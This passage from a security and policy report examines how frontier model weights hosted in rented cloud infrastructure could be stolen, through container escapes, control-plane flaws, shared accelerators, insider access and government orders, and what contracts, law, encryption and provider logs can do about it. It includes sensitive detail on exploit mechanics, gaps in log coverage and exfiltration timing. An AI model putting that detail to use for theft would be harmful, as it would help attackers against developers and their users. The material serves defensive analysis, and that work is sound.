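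The weakness was in a feature for displaying data in interactive notebooks. Wiz's *ChaosDB* explains that Microsoft added the feature in 2019 and turned it on automatically for all Cosmos DB databases in February 2021. Several configuration errors in the feature let Wiz obtain other customers' primary keys. These keys remain valid for a long time and allow the holder to read, change or delete everything in a database.

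Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August 2021, and Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours, according to BornCity's *Azure*. Microsoft (2021) said its investigation indicated that neither the researchers nor anyone else had used the flaw to access customer data. It told customers whose keys the research might have exposed to generate new ones. This was necessary because disabling the feature did not cancel keys that someone had already copied.

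ChaosDB, a five-year-old flaw that exposed databases rather than model weights, still matters to a developer that rents dedicated machines, because an attacker didn't need to share hardware with the victim. If a similar flaw exposed the keys to a storage service, a thief could copy a weights file even if no other customer had ever used the developer's hardware. Encrypting the file with a key held outside the provider's systems would still protect it.

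Large platforms continue to have flaws in their internal systems. Wiz's *Off Guard* lists CVE-2026-3854 among the company's recent findings. This critical flaw in the internal infrastructure of GitHub, the software-hosting platform owned by Microsoft, let an attacker run code on GitHub.com. GitHub is not an AI cloud, but many customers depend on its internal systems to keep their private code separate.

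### Escaping through Nvidia's software

Nvidia's Container Toolkit is standard software for connecting containers to the GPUs on their host, and many AI platforms come with it installed. In September 2024, Wiz reported that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to take control of the host. The attacker had to run a specially prepared container on a host with a vulnerable version of the toolkit. If a cloud service with such hosts accepts customers' containers, anyone with an ordinary account can do this.

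The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a timing error. The toolkit checked that an action was safe, but conditions could change before it carried out the action. *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Nvidia released a corrected version on 26 September, 25 days after Wiz's report. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* later found that the correction was incomplete and might leave systems vulnerable.

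Wiz also tried the flaw on two commercial services. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describe how far they got:

- At Replicate, they escaped to the host and found the password to the customer queue that Wiz had reached earlier by another route. This again exposed prompts and outputs, including those of private models. Encrypting the queue's traffic did not help, because the host's files contained the password.
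- At Paperspace, a GPU cloud owned by DigitalOcean, the host held powerful credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. With these, they could list more than 700 machines. The credentials opened the way to customers' secrets, source code and models.

In 2025, Wiz found another flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with the same severity score. A privileged program on the host accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could again take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* says an attacker on a shared machine could steal the models of every other customer on it. Nvidia disclosed the flaw and published a fix on 15 July 2025, about two months after Wiz submitted it at a hacking contest in Berlin.

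Wiz says that managed AI services at all the major cloud providers depend on this toolkit, but it did not report using either flaw to escape into another customer's environment at AWS, Microsoft or Google. A provider can run each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside a virtual machine that holds no other customer's data. Wiz recommends this kind of second barrier because it does not consider containers strong enough on their own.

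### What a shared accelerator can reveal

There is much less public evidence about theft through the accelerator itself. Wiz set out to investigate whether customers who share a GPU could read one another's models, but put that work aside when it saw how much of the toolkit was open to attack. Its findings therefore concern the software around the GPU.

Two customers can share a GPU at the same time or one after the other. If they take turns, the provider must clear the memory between them, or the second may find part of the first customer's model. If they use it at the same time, the hardware and drivers must keep their memory separate. Even then, one customer may learn something about the other from its effect on speed or shared caches.

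*LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee et al., 2026) warns of leaked prompts and of spying through such side channels. It links both risks to shared memory and a shared key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to process earlier text again. The cache contains information about users' conversations, so a leak would harm those users but would not give a thief the weights.

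Jain and colleagues describe two ways to reach the weights more directly. In the first, a tenant controls a GPU connected to the victim's by NVLink and uses that connection to look into the victim's memory, though they say only that such a GPU has "potential visibility" into its neighbours. The second relies on earlier research called TunnelS, which copied data from GPU memory over the PCIe connection when it was idle. TunnelS ran no code on the victim's host and did not interrupt the model, but it required modified drivers. A customer who rents a whole server can probably modify that server's drivers, but one who only uploads models to a hosting service should not be able to.

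Frontier models fill the memory of many accelerators, which leaves little room for another customer to use the same chip at the same time. The weights are more likely to leak when a developer returns machines to the provider, or when different customers' GPUs remain connected to one another.

### How far the cases apply to frontier developers

The table shows whose barrier failed in each case and how close the researchers came to other customers' models.

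| Case | Whose barrier failed | Closest approach to other customers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Hugging Face's | Passwords and keys that could have led to private models |
| Replicate, January 2024 | Replicate's | Could have sent requests to private models |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | SAP's | Administrator access that could have exposed models |
| Replicate, through Nvidia's toolkit | Nvidia's and Replicate's | Prompts and outputs of private models |
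| Paperspace, through Nvidia's toolkit | Nvidia's and DigitalOcean's | Credentials that opened the way to models |
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Microsoft's | None; the flaw exposed databases |

Hugging Face ran the affected service on AWS, and Replicate used Google Cloud. Wiz broke the barriers that Hugging Face and Replicate had built between their own customers on shared clusters, not the ones between customers of AWS or Google Cloud. Anthropic's position is more like Hugging Face's than like that of Hugging Face's users, because Anthropic rents machines from a large cloud and decides what runs on them.

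The cases are therefore weak evidence that a stranger could take Claude's weights from AWS, but stronger evidence against putting valuable weights on a small hosting service that runs strangers' code nearby. The attacks did not require a state's resources. Wiz credits the same five researchers with both the Hugging Face and SAP work, and a group of that size is closer to RAND's crime syndicates (OC3) than to its state agencies.

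A frontier developer can also create this risk on its own machines. If it lets its users run code or upload altered models on the servers that hold the weights, those users pose the same kind of threat as other customers sharing a cloud machine. Unvetted software is a similar danger. Wiz notes that a machine with only one customer is still vulnerable to the Nvidia flaws if that customer runs a malicious container from an untrusted source.

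### Shared machines, dedicated hosts and reserved clusters

A developer can pay for more isolation from other customers. A dedicated host is a physical server that runs only one customer's virtual machines. A reserved cluster is a group of servers and accelerators that the provider sets aside for one customer, often with the fast connections between them. Anthropic's use of the full capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre is a very large example. Providers' products differ in detail, but the arrangements should broadly compare as follows.

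| Route | Shared machine | Dedicated host | Reserved cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a container or virtual machine | Open; the attacker may land beside the weights | Closed to neighbours; open to malicious code that the developer runs itself | The same as a dedicated host |
| Control-plane flaw | Open | Open | Open, unless the cluster has a separate control plane |
| Shared accelerator | Open if the provider divides chips between customers or fails to clear them | No simultaneous sharing within the server; leftovers and links to other servers remain a risk | Mostly closed if the reservation includes the links; leftovers remain a risk when it ends |
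| Shared network or storage | Open | Open | Narrower; storage and the management network are often still shared |

Dedicated hosts are most useful against escapes, because no other customer's program should be on the server. They would not have stopped ChaosDB, and they do not prevent an attacker who can impersonate the developer in the control plane from requesting a copy of a disk.

A reserved cluster also separates the connections between accelerators, which a dedicated host may not do, and this matters for a model that spans several racks. The developer should ask the provider to show where the reserved network ends and which outside systems can reach it. Even a single-tenant facility may depend on the provider's shared control plane.

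Exclusive hardware can be wasteful for a small model. Noor and colleagues explain that a single service often leaves much of a GPU's computing power or memory unused, so providers have a reason to divide GPUs between customers. A frontier developer fills whole machines anyway and should lose less by insisting on exclusive use.

The developer may have less choice if a cloud provider sells the model through the provider's own platform. The developer should then ask whether the provider ever runs other customers' code on the servers that hold the weights.

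### Why the provider has to be the defender

A developer cannot inspect the other tenants on a cloud, and it cannot fix the hypervisor beneath its own machines or the provider's control plane. When Wiz found the flaws at Replicate, SAP and Microsoft, only those companies could fix them.

The provider may also learn of a flaw long before its customers do. Wiz withheld the technical details of CVE-2024-0132 for an extended period so that Nvidia and the cloud providers could fix it first. This gave attackers less information, but left customers without advance notice dependent on their provider to act. The provider also holds most of the logs that would show whether anyone exploited a flaw before the fix.

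The developer may still have to install some updates itself. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) announced an Amazon Linux update for the second Nvidia flaw two days after Nvidia published the flaw. Customers often run Amazon Linux on rented machines, where they are generally responsible for installing updates. Confidential computing gives the developer a second barrier against a tenant who takes over the host.

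For urgent repairs to the host itself, the developer still depends on some of the same staff it may distrust.

### The duties in ETSI TS 104 033

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a technical specification with duties that developers can ask hosting platforms to meet. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the specification, TS 104 033, covers platforms that host AI in data centres and at smaller sites closer to users. The table links its main duties to the four routes and suggests evidence a developer could request.

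| Duty | Route it helps to close | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Give users and systems only the access they need, and prohibit remote access to root (full administrator) accounts | Control plane | A test of which identities and permissions a customer's container can obtain |
| Isolate users and workloads on shared accelerators | Shared accelerator | A trial in which one account tries to read test data that another has loaded or left behind |
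| Protect models in storage, in transit and during processing | Network and storage | A map of every connection that carries weights, with the encryption used on each |
| Manage a separate set of keys for each tenant, and tie decryption to particular hardware | Storage and control plane | Proof that neither another tenant's credentials nor another machine can unlock the file |
| Support secure boot, which checks that nobody has altered the system's software | Escape, by making lasting changes to the host harder | Attestation of the software now running |
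| Protect AI-related logs from alteration or deletion | All four, after an attack | The logs from a simulated attack, including any attempt to erase them |

Several of these duties match weaknesses that Wiz found. Replicate did not encrypt its internal traffic, and Hugging Face gave a customer's container far more access than it needed. But a provider could satisfy a general duty to isolate accelerators with anything from a software setting to separate machines, so the developer still needs to specify the type of barrier and how it will be tested.

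A technical specification also binds a provider only if a law or contract requires compliance. ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Help Net Security's summary uses "must" for protecting data in transit but "should" for isolation on shared accelerators. A developer that wants to rely on TS 104 033 should cite the exact clauses and turn any recommendation it depends on into an obligation.

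## What contracts promise and what governments can compel

Once a provider accepts duties like ETSI's in a contract, the developer can enforce them. A contract can also include a non-access commitment, a promise that the provider's staff do not or cannot access a customer's content. The promise doesn't keep a thief out, but it gives the customer a legal claim. If AWS had described its Nitro design only in a blog post, a customer who found a hidden way in could complain of misleading marketing. A contract clause lets the customer claim damages for breach, and it gives AWS's lawyers a reason to object if engineers propose a change that would make the clause false.

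### The Nitro clause

AWS made such a commitment in 2023. The controls that keep its staff out were so fundamental to Nitro, AWS (2023) explained, that it had added them to the Service Terms that apply to every customer. In section 96 of the May 2026 version, AWS makes three statements:

1. Its staff do not have access to customers' content on EC2 machines that use Nitro.
2. Staff have no technical means or API with which to read, copy, extract or change that content. The same is true of encrypted disks attached to those machines.
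3. AWS always logs access to the APIs that staff use to run the machines, and always requires authentication and authorisation.

Section 96 covers only machines and the encrypted disks attached to them. It leaves out storage services, where the master copy of the weights probably sits, as well as the key service, Bedrock and unencrypted disks. The clause does not mention accelerators, although a GPU inside a Nitro machine is arguably part of the machine. AWS's 2024 post does name its accelerators, but AWS's Customer Agreement states that nothing outside the agreement and the policies it incorporates binds either party. A developer that relies on the post should have AWS repeat the claim in a signed contract.

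Section 96 is harder to apply to physical attacks. A technician who fits an interposer, as in Battering RAM, has a technical means of reading content, and a developer would argue that the existence of such a device makes the section untrue. AWS could reply that it was describing the functions it builds into its machines. How a court or arbitrator would read the clause is untested.

Section 96 of the Service Terms has no exceptions, even for emergencies or legal orders. The Customer Agreement does, but the Service Terms take priority where the two conflict. AWS also sells Outposts, which are AWS servers installed in the customer's own building. Commitments that depend on AWS's control of physical security do not apply to them.

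AWS offers no specific remedy for a breach of section 96, so a customer has to rely on the Customer Agreement, which provides the services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. AWS can also change the terms at any time by posting a new version on its website. A developer that wants the promise to last through a multi-year deal has to negotiate that separately. Anthropic, with its $110 billion commitment, is in a good position to do so.

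### Four promises and how a customer would catch a breach

The closest terms in Microsoft's and Google's standard contracts restrict staff access but do not state that staff are unable to gain it. The table compares four promises that a phrase like "we do not access your data" can conflate. The Microsoft and Google entries summarise data protection and AI terms that the companies have used for some years, so a developer should check the current wording.

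| Promise | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot access content | Section 96, for Nitro machines and attached encrypted disks | No general equivalent; limits staff to the access their work requires, with management oversight | No general equivalent; limits access to authorised staff |
| Staff will not access content | Except to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law | Except to provide the services and for related business operations, or to comply with the law | Except to provide the services or follow the customer's instructions, or to comply with the law |
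| The provider will not use content for its own models | Will not use it to compete with the customer's products | Will not train generative foundation models on it without permission | Will not train or fine-tune models on it without permission |
| The provider will tell the customer about access | Gives notice of legal demands, unless the law forbids it | The same, plus requests through Customer Lockbox | The same, plus access logs and Access Approval |

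AWS breaks its promise that staff *cannot* access content as soon as it gives them a means of access, even if nobody uses it. The developer needs to prove only that the means exists. EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers, so the developer would probably learn of it from a whistleblower, a security researcher or AWS itself. If an arbitrator ordered AWS to produce its design documents and source code, they would provide the proof. Without a theft, however, the developer would struggle to show a loss.

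A breach of a promise that staff *will not* access content is harder to prove, because the same action can be legitimate or not depending on its purpose. An engineer may read a server's memory to repair a fault or to copy the weights. To show which, the developer would need the access log, the support ticket that justified the work, and perhaps the engineer's testimony, but the provider controls both records and employs the engineer.

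If a host uses stolen weights in its own models, an expert who could compare the weights would probably recognise a lightly altered copy. But the developer would first have to persuade a court or arbitrator to order the host to produce its model, perhaps by pointing to suspicious similarities in behaviour. A host that only studied the architecture, or trained a new model on the stolen model's answers, would leave much less evidence. It could also claim to have collected the answers through the developer's public service, which might break the developer's rules but would not be theft of the weights.

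AWS's promise about use also has exceptions for some products. If the malware scanner in GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, identifies a customer's file as harmful, AWS may store the file and use it to improve GuardDuty unless the customer has opted out. A weights file in the pickle format can run code, so the scanner might mistake it for malware.

If a provider breaks its promise to tell the developer about access, the developer can find out only by learning of the access in another way. The provider's silence may also be lawful, because a court can forbid it to disclose a demand. A developer that runs its own key service can check the log for key releases that no planned start-up explains, which gives it specific events to ask the provider about.

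### How much loss the contract leaves uncovered

Under AWS's June 2026 Customer Agreement, neither AWS nor the customer is liable to the other for lost profits, indirect losses or "the value of your content". Any other liability is capped at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months.

Suppose a developer pays AWS $4 billion a year for the machines that run its model, and someone at AWS steals the weights. Suppose the weights are worth $20 billion to the developer, counting $3 billion to train a replacement and $17 billion in future profit it would lose to a rival with a copy. The developer spends another $100 million to investigate the theft and replace its keys, so its total loss is $20.1 billion.

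| How a court or arbitrator treats AWS's limits | Most that AWS would pay | Loss left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Applies both the exclusions and the cap | $0.1 billion | $20 billion |
| Sets aside the exclusions but applies the cap | $4 billion | $16.1 billion |
| Sets aside both | $20.1 billion | None |

The assumed fees are reasonable. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in its 2026 financial year, although that includes a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as cloud fees. For a smaller developer, the cap covers a smaller share of the weights' value. If the developer pays $50 million a year and its weights are worth $2 billion, the cap covers 2.5 per cent.

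The cap is also low early in a contract. Three months after the developer in the example starts paying, it has spent $1 billion on the machines, so the cap is $1 billion. The model may be most valuable then, because it is new.

The exclusions and the cap do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct if the customer has an account in the European Union and contracts with AWS's European company. A theft that AWS's management ordered should therefore fall in the bottom row of the table. If a technician stole the weights against the company's orders, the developer would have to show that the technician's misconduct counted as AWS's own, or that AWS had been grossly negligent.

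Elsewhere, the cap does not apply to liability that the law forbids a party to limit. AWS added references to limits imposed by applicable law when it revised the agreement in September 2025. Many American states refuse to enforce a limit on liability for deliberate wrongdoing, but how they would treat stolen weights under this agreement is untested.

Customers who contract with AWS's main American company must settle most disputes by arbitration, with limited review by the courts. Either side can still ask a court to stop the misuse of intellectual property. A quick injunction may help the developer more than damages, though it cannot recover a copy that has already gone to a third party.

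A developer that negotiates its own contract should ask AWS to name the weights as protected content, drop the exclusion for the value of content when that content is weights, and accept unlimited liability for theft by AWS staff. A provider may refuse to take on a $20 billion risk for $4 billion in fees, so a separate, higher cap for weights is a more realistic request.

### What trade-secret law adds

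Trade-secret law can protect weights even if the contract does not mention them. The main American civil statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model should qualify, although courts have had few chances to rule on them. A developer that encrypts its weights and gets the provider's written commitment not to access them has better evidence of reasonable measures than one that does neither.

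A court can order the thief to stop using the secret and to pay for the owner's loss and any further gain the thief made. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. In the example, a $20 billion loss could lead to a $60 billion award.

AWS could argue that its contractual limits still apply, because they cover claims under "any cause of action or theory of liability". Courts have not tested whether a company can rely on such a limit after deliberately stealing a customer's model. The limits protect AWS, its affiliates and its licensors but do not mention employees, so the developer could also sue the individuals responsible, though few of them could pay more than a tiny part of the loss.

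A contract cannot limit criminal penalties. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret for commercial advantage faces up to 10 years in prison. A company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, the maximum prison term is 15 years.

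American law also protects a provider's employees from trade-secret liability if they reveal a secret while reporting a suspected theft in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

Prosecutors have used these laws against AI company insiders. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data-centre software. Ding stole from his own employer, so the case is better evidence of the legal risk a lone insider faces than of the risk a cloud company faces if it steals from a customer.

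### Whether the threat of ruin deters a host

The size of these businesses strengthens Hodak's argument that a host would lose far more from theft than it could gain. Infobae reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its total revenue. Its cloud business, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion in the same quarter. If Microsoft stole from one developer, every bank, government and rival AI company on Azure would have to wonder whether its own data was safe. The executives involved would also risk prison.

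Past scandals give some reason to doubt that ruin would follow. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sued Uber in 2017 over self-driving car secrets that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken to Uber. Alphabet was both an investor in Uber and its competitor, much as some cloud hosts are to the developers they serve. Uber denied using the secrets and settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski was sentenced to prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

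Microsoft's customers have also tolerated serious security failures. Azure's revenue grew 48 per cent in the year to September 2026, despite the Storm-0558 intrusion in 2023 and the revelations about digital escorts in 2025. Customers might react much more strongly to deliberate theft than to poor security, but many could not leave quickly, because they have long commitments and spare computing capacity is scarce.

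Whether stealing the weights would be profitable depends heavily on the chance of detection. As a rough calculation, suppose a copy is worth $20 billion to the host. If caught, the host would pay the maximum fine of $60 billion and lose a year's revenue from a developer that pays it $40 billion, the annual rate TechCrunch calculated for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The penalty would total $100 billion, so the theft would be profitable on average if the chance of being caught were below 20 per cent. Civil damages and the loss of other customers would lower that threshold. So would a lower, more realistic value for the copy, since a host that had to hide its use would probably get less out of the weights than the developer does.

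The deterrent is probably strong enough for the leaders of a large cloud company in most circumstances. It is much weaker for a technician with money troubles, who does not share in the company's losses, and it does not apply when a government orders the access.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has much less reason to steal OpenAI's models than other hosts do, because it already has rights to them. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but did not say whether the licence includes the weights.

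In October 2025, the companies gave more detail about their earlier agreement. OpenAI (2025) said that Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning confidential methods for developing models, would end by 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Research IP included models meant only for internal use. For other models, it excluded the weights, the architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning them, and OpenAI stated that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

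Reporters read this in opposite ways. The Decoder took it to mean that Microsoft still had rights to architectures and weights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would not have access to weights, at least for some models. The Decoder's reading better fits OpenAI's wording, which excludes weights from the rights that expire early. But these announcements summarize a contract, and a right to use a model does not prove that Microsoft keeps its own copy. In its April announcement, Microsoft did not repeat the distinction or say whether it still applied.

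If Microsoft does have rights to the weights, an executive who wants to use them doesn't need to have them stolen. The companies could still disagree about what the licence permits. The October terms, for example, limited the computing power behind models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. OpenAI would find it hard to detect a breach of that limit from outside.

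The licence could also make other attackers more dangerous. If more Microsoft employees have legitimate access to the weights, more of them could misuse that access, and an outsider has more accounts to take over. Because Microsoft is entitled to access, a simple non-access commitment would make little sense. OpenAI instead needs a contract that specifies who may handle the weights, on which machines and for what purpose, and that requires Microsoft to protect its copies as well as OpenAI protects its own.

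### Orders under the CLOUD Act

AWS's Customer Agreement lets AWS access or disclose a customer's content if the law or a binding government order requires it. AWS promises to notify the customer unless doing so would break the law.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is stored in another country. The act extended the reach of existing orders but did not create a new kind of demand. Investigators generally still need a warrant under the Stored Communications Act to obtain the content of a customer's files, which requires probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a crime.

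Weights plausibly fall within that law. It covers material that customers send to a provider for storage or processing, and the results of that processing, so it could cover a model that the developer trained on the provider's machines. This reading is untested in court. Investigators would also have to explain why a model's weights were evidence of a crime, which they could probably do only in unusual cases, such as the theft of a model.

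Investigators who obtain a customer's data from a cloud provider with a warrant do not have to notify the customer, and a judge can forbid the provider from doing so. Since 2017, however, the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself, where practical, before approaching its cloud provider. A large American developer would therefore often receive the demand directly.

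### Section 702 of FISA

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the general procedures each year. The government can then direct a provider to secretly supply information, facilities or assistance, so the customer would normally never find out. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition could cover data-centre operators.

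The agencies may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, so this would be an unlikely way to obtain Claude from Anthropic. A foreign developer that rents machines from an American cloud company is more exposed, though it is uncertain whether a weights file counts as the kind of communication or foreign intelligence that the law covers. The court does much of its work in secret, so a developer might not know if the court had already ruled on the question. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, two senators complained in October 2026 that the government had missed the legal deadline to publish a ruling from March.

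Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that existing court orders let the agencies continue to collect until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that collection had not fallen substantially, but argued for a prompt renewal so that internet companies would not refuse to comply. Whether a provider may refuse a directive during the lapse is unsettled. Before the law expired, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* noted a debate over what a lapse would mean.

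### The UK's Investigatory Powers Act

British law lets the authorities obtain a wider range of material. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence services can seek an equipment interference warrant, which authorises them to break into or alter equipment to obtain communications or "any other information". That wording covers weights more easily than the American laws do. A minister must approve the warrant on grounds such as national security, and a judicial commissioner must confirm it. A telecommunications operator may then have to help, and the act defines such operators broadly enough to include many cloud services. The operator generally may not tell its customer.

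The government can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires an operator to maintain the ability to assist with later warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. In 2025, Apple withdrew an encrypted storage option from British users after reportedly receiving such a notice. Nobody has publicly reported the use of either power to obtain a model's weights, and how the act applies to weights is untested.

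### How customer-held keys change what a provider can hand over

An order to a provider is less useful if the provider cannot read what it holds. Britain can order a provider to remove encryption that the provider applied itself, so this power should not reach encryption that a developer applied independently. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. What a provider could give a government therefore depends largely on where the developer keeps its key.

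| Arrangement | Stored weights file | Weights on a running server |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the provider's key service | Readable, if the provider can use the key or alter the service to do so | Readable, if the provider can capture the server's memory |
| The developer holds the key elsewhere; no TEE | Encrypted | Readable, if the provider can capture the server's memory |
| The developer holds the key and releases it only to a TEE | Encrypted | Protected from the host's software, but open to physical attacks on the TEE |

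In 2022, AWS introduced External Key Store, which lets customers keep their encryption keys outside AWS. AWS presents it mainly as a way to satisfy regulators who require this. Keeping the keys outside helps protect the stored weights file, as long as the developer's key service refuses requests it does not recognise.

If ordered to hand over the contents of a Nitro server's memory, AWS could reply that it has no means of reading it. The government might then demand that AWS write and sign software that can read it. Whether American law allows this is unsettled. In 2016, Apple fought a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped the case after it found another way in. Section 702 lets the government require assistance, but it is not publicly clear how far that power extends to new software.

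A government that cannot get readable weights from the host can demand the decryption key from a developer within its jurisdiction. British law, for example, gives the authorities a separate power to require people to disclose keys they hold. The developer may have to comply, and perhaps keep the demand secret, but it at least knows about the demand and can challenge it in court.

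## Using the provider to watch for theft

Wherever the developer keeps its key, the provider controls the building, the servers and the network. If a technician or an outsider tries to steal the weights, the provider has its own reasons to catch them and is often the only party that could notice in time. A developer that distrusts its provider in some roles may therefore still want the provider's help detecting theft.

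### What only the provider can see

| Event | What the provider can record | What the developer sees unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters the data hall | Badge use, camera footage | Nothing |
| Someone opens a server or swaps a part | Maintenance tickets, parts inventories, outages | A machine that goes offline, and perhaps a changed attestation |
| An administrator works on the host | The administrator's commands and permissions | Usually nothing |
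| Data leaves the site | The volume, time and destination of all traffic, including the host's own | Only the traffic of its own software |
| An attacker tries the same method on other customers | Alerts from across the cloud | Nothing, until the provider warns it |

Providers collect much of this anyway. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that they keep technical data on large AI workloads for billing, managing capacity and tracking service guarantees. The same records can help investigators after an incident. Google Cloud says that automated systems audit its staff's access to customer data in real time and alert its security teams to anything suspicious.

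Those alerts go to Google's staff rather than to the customer. The bottom row of the table depends even more on the willingness of the provider to share information, since it may not want to tell one customer about an attack on another. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance for AI security, and confidential computing fourth.

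### The records that customers receive

Google's Access Transparency logs are the most detailed records of this kind that a large provider describes publicly. They record actions by Google's staff, while ordinary audit logs record those of the customer's own staff. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* lists what an entry contains: the resource, the action, the time, the reason, and the employee's job family, employer and country. It does not list the employee's name. If an AI support agent accessed the resource, the entry identifies it as an AI agent and leaves the location blank.

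The reason logged for an access is one of five codes, which cover a customer's support request, Google's own maintenance, a production alert, a legal demand, and a review for security or abuse. A developer can set an alarm for when the number of log entries passes a threshold. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* suggests matching the logs with Access Approval requests to trace a case from the support ticket to the access.

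Google's sample entry reached the logging system about 13 seconds after the access, though Google's description of the logs gives no maximum delay. The contents of the entries are a bigger problem for catching a thief than the delay. An entry marked as a data read means that the employee had permission to read customer data, but the employee may not have read any. No listed field gives the amount of data, so glancing at one setting and copying a terabyte could leave similar entries.

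Coverage has improved. The logs include rented virtual machines, storage and Google's key service, and Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes* record that TPU support became generally available in September 2025. But on Vertex AI, Google Cloud does not promise to log staff access when a customer uses its own container to serve a model it trained itself. A developer that runs its own model and serving software there therefore cannot count on the logs to show staff access.

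These logs have the same exclusions as Access Approval. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* adds that if the customer's own permissions give a Google employee access, that access appears only in the customer's audit logs, and only if the customer has turned them on. An intruder who took over a developer's administrator account could grant such a permission.

Microsoft's counterpart is slower. *Transparency logs (preview)* describes a monthly report that Microsoft emails to government and regulated customers on the first Wednesday, so an access just after one report could take up to five weeks to appear. The report gives the engineer's role and office location, the Azure service involved and the maximum session length. It covers only access through Microsoft's system for temporary permissions and leaves out data-centre hardware and government requests, so a technician with a memory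 probe would not appear in it.

Techzine's *Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty isn't all it's cracked up to be* objected that Microsoft never stated that the logs must report every access, and that it offered the logs only to "eligible customers". The article drew on a source at VMware, which had a commercial interest in the comparison, but the point about the wording is fair.

Microsoft later announced Data Guardian, a stricter system for Europe. According to *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, staff who live in Europe will approve and watch all remote access by Microsoft engineers in real time, and a tamper-evident ledger will record each session. InfoQ (2025) still listed Data Guardian as a future feature that November.

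### Why these logs need independent support

A tamper-evident ledger makes it hard to alter an entry without anyone noticing. Microsoft already sells one, Azure confidential ledger, which runs on at least three identical machines with attested TEEs. Microsoft says users can verify its entries cryptographically. Such a ledger would stop an administrator from deleting the record of a theft. It would not help if the administrator had found a way in that left no record, or if an executive had ordered engineers to build such a way in.

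The provider's access log, like its other records, is good evidence of whether a technician or a single administrator stole the weights, but it proves very little about theft by an executive or under a state order. An outsider could suppress entries only by also breaking into the logging system. Google's exclusion of access by automated systems is a particular weakness, because an executive may have authority over everyone who reviews those systems' code.

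A developer can make omissions riskier for the provider by collecting evidence that the provider does not control:

- **A live copy of the log.** If entries go to the developer's own storage as the provider writes them, nobody at the provider can remove them later.
- **The developer's own key log.** It may show an unplanned key release even if the provider's log shows nothing.
- **Test accesses.** The developer can open a support case that requires an engineer to read a dummy file, then check that the right entry appears. This tests the normal route but not a hidden one.
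- **A meter on the outgoing link.** The developer, or a firm that works for it, counts what leaves the site and compares the total with the provider's figures.

A provider's own logs are more useful when the customer can read them too, as the State Department's discovery of the Storm-0558 intrusion showed.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Measuring outgoing traffic is promising because the weights are so large. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds.

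| Speed of the link | 1 terabyte | The same model reduced to a quarter of its size | 1 terabyte split over ten such links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |

A thief can reach the middle column by rounding each number in the model from 16 bits to 4, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The copy loses some quality but may still be worth stealing. Larger models take proportionally longer.

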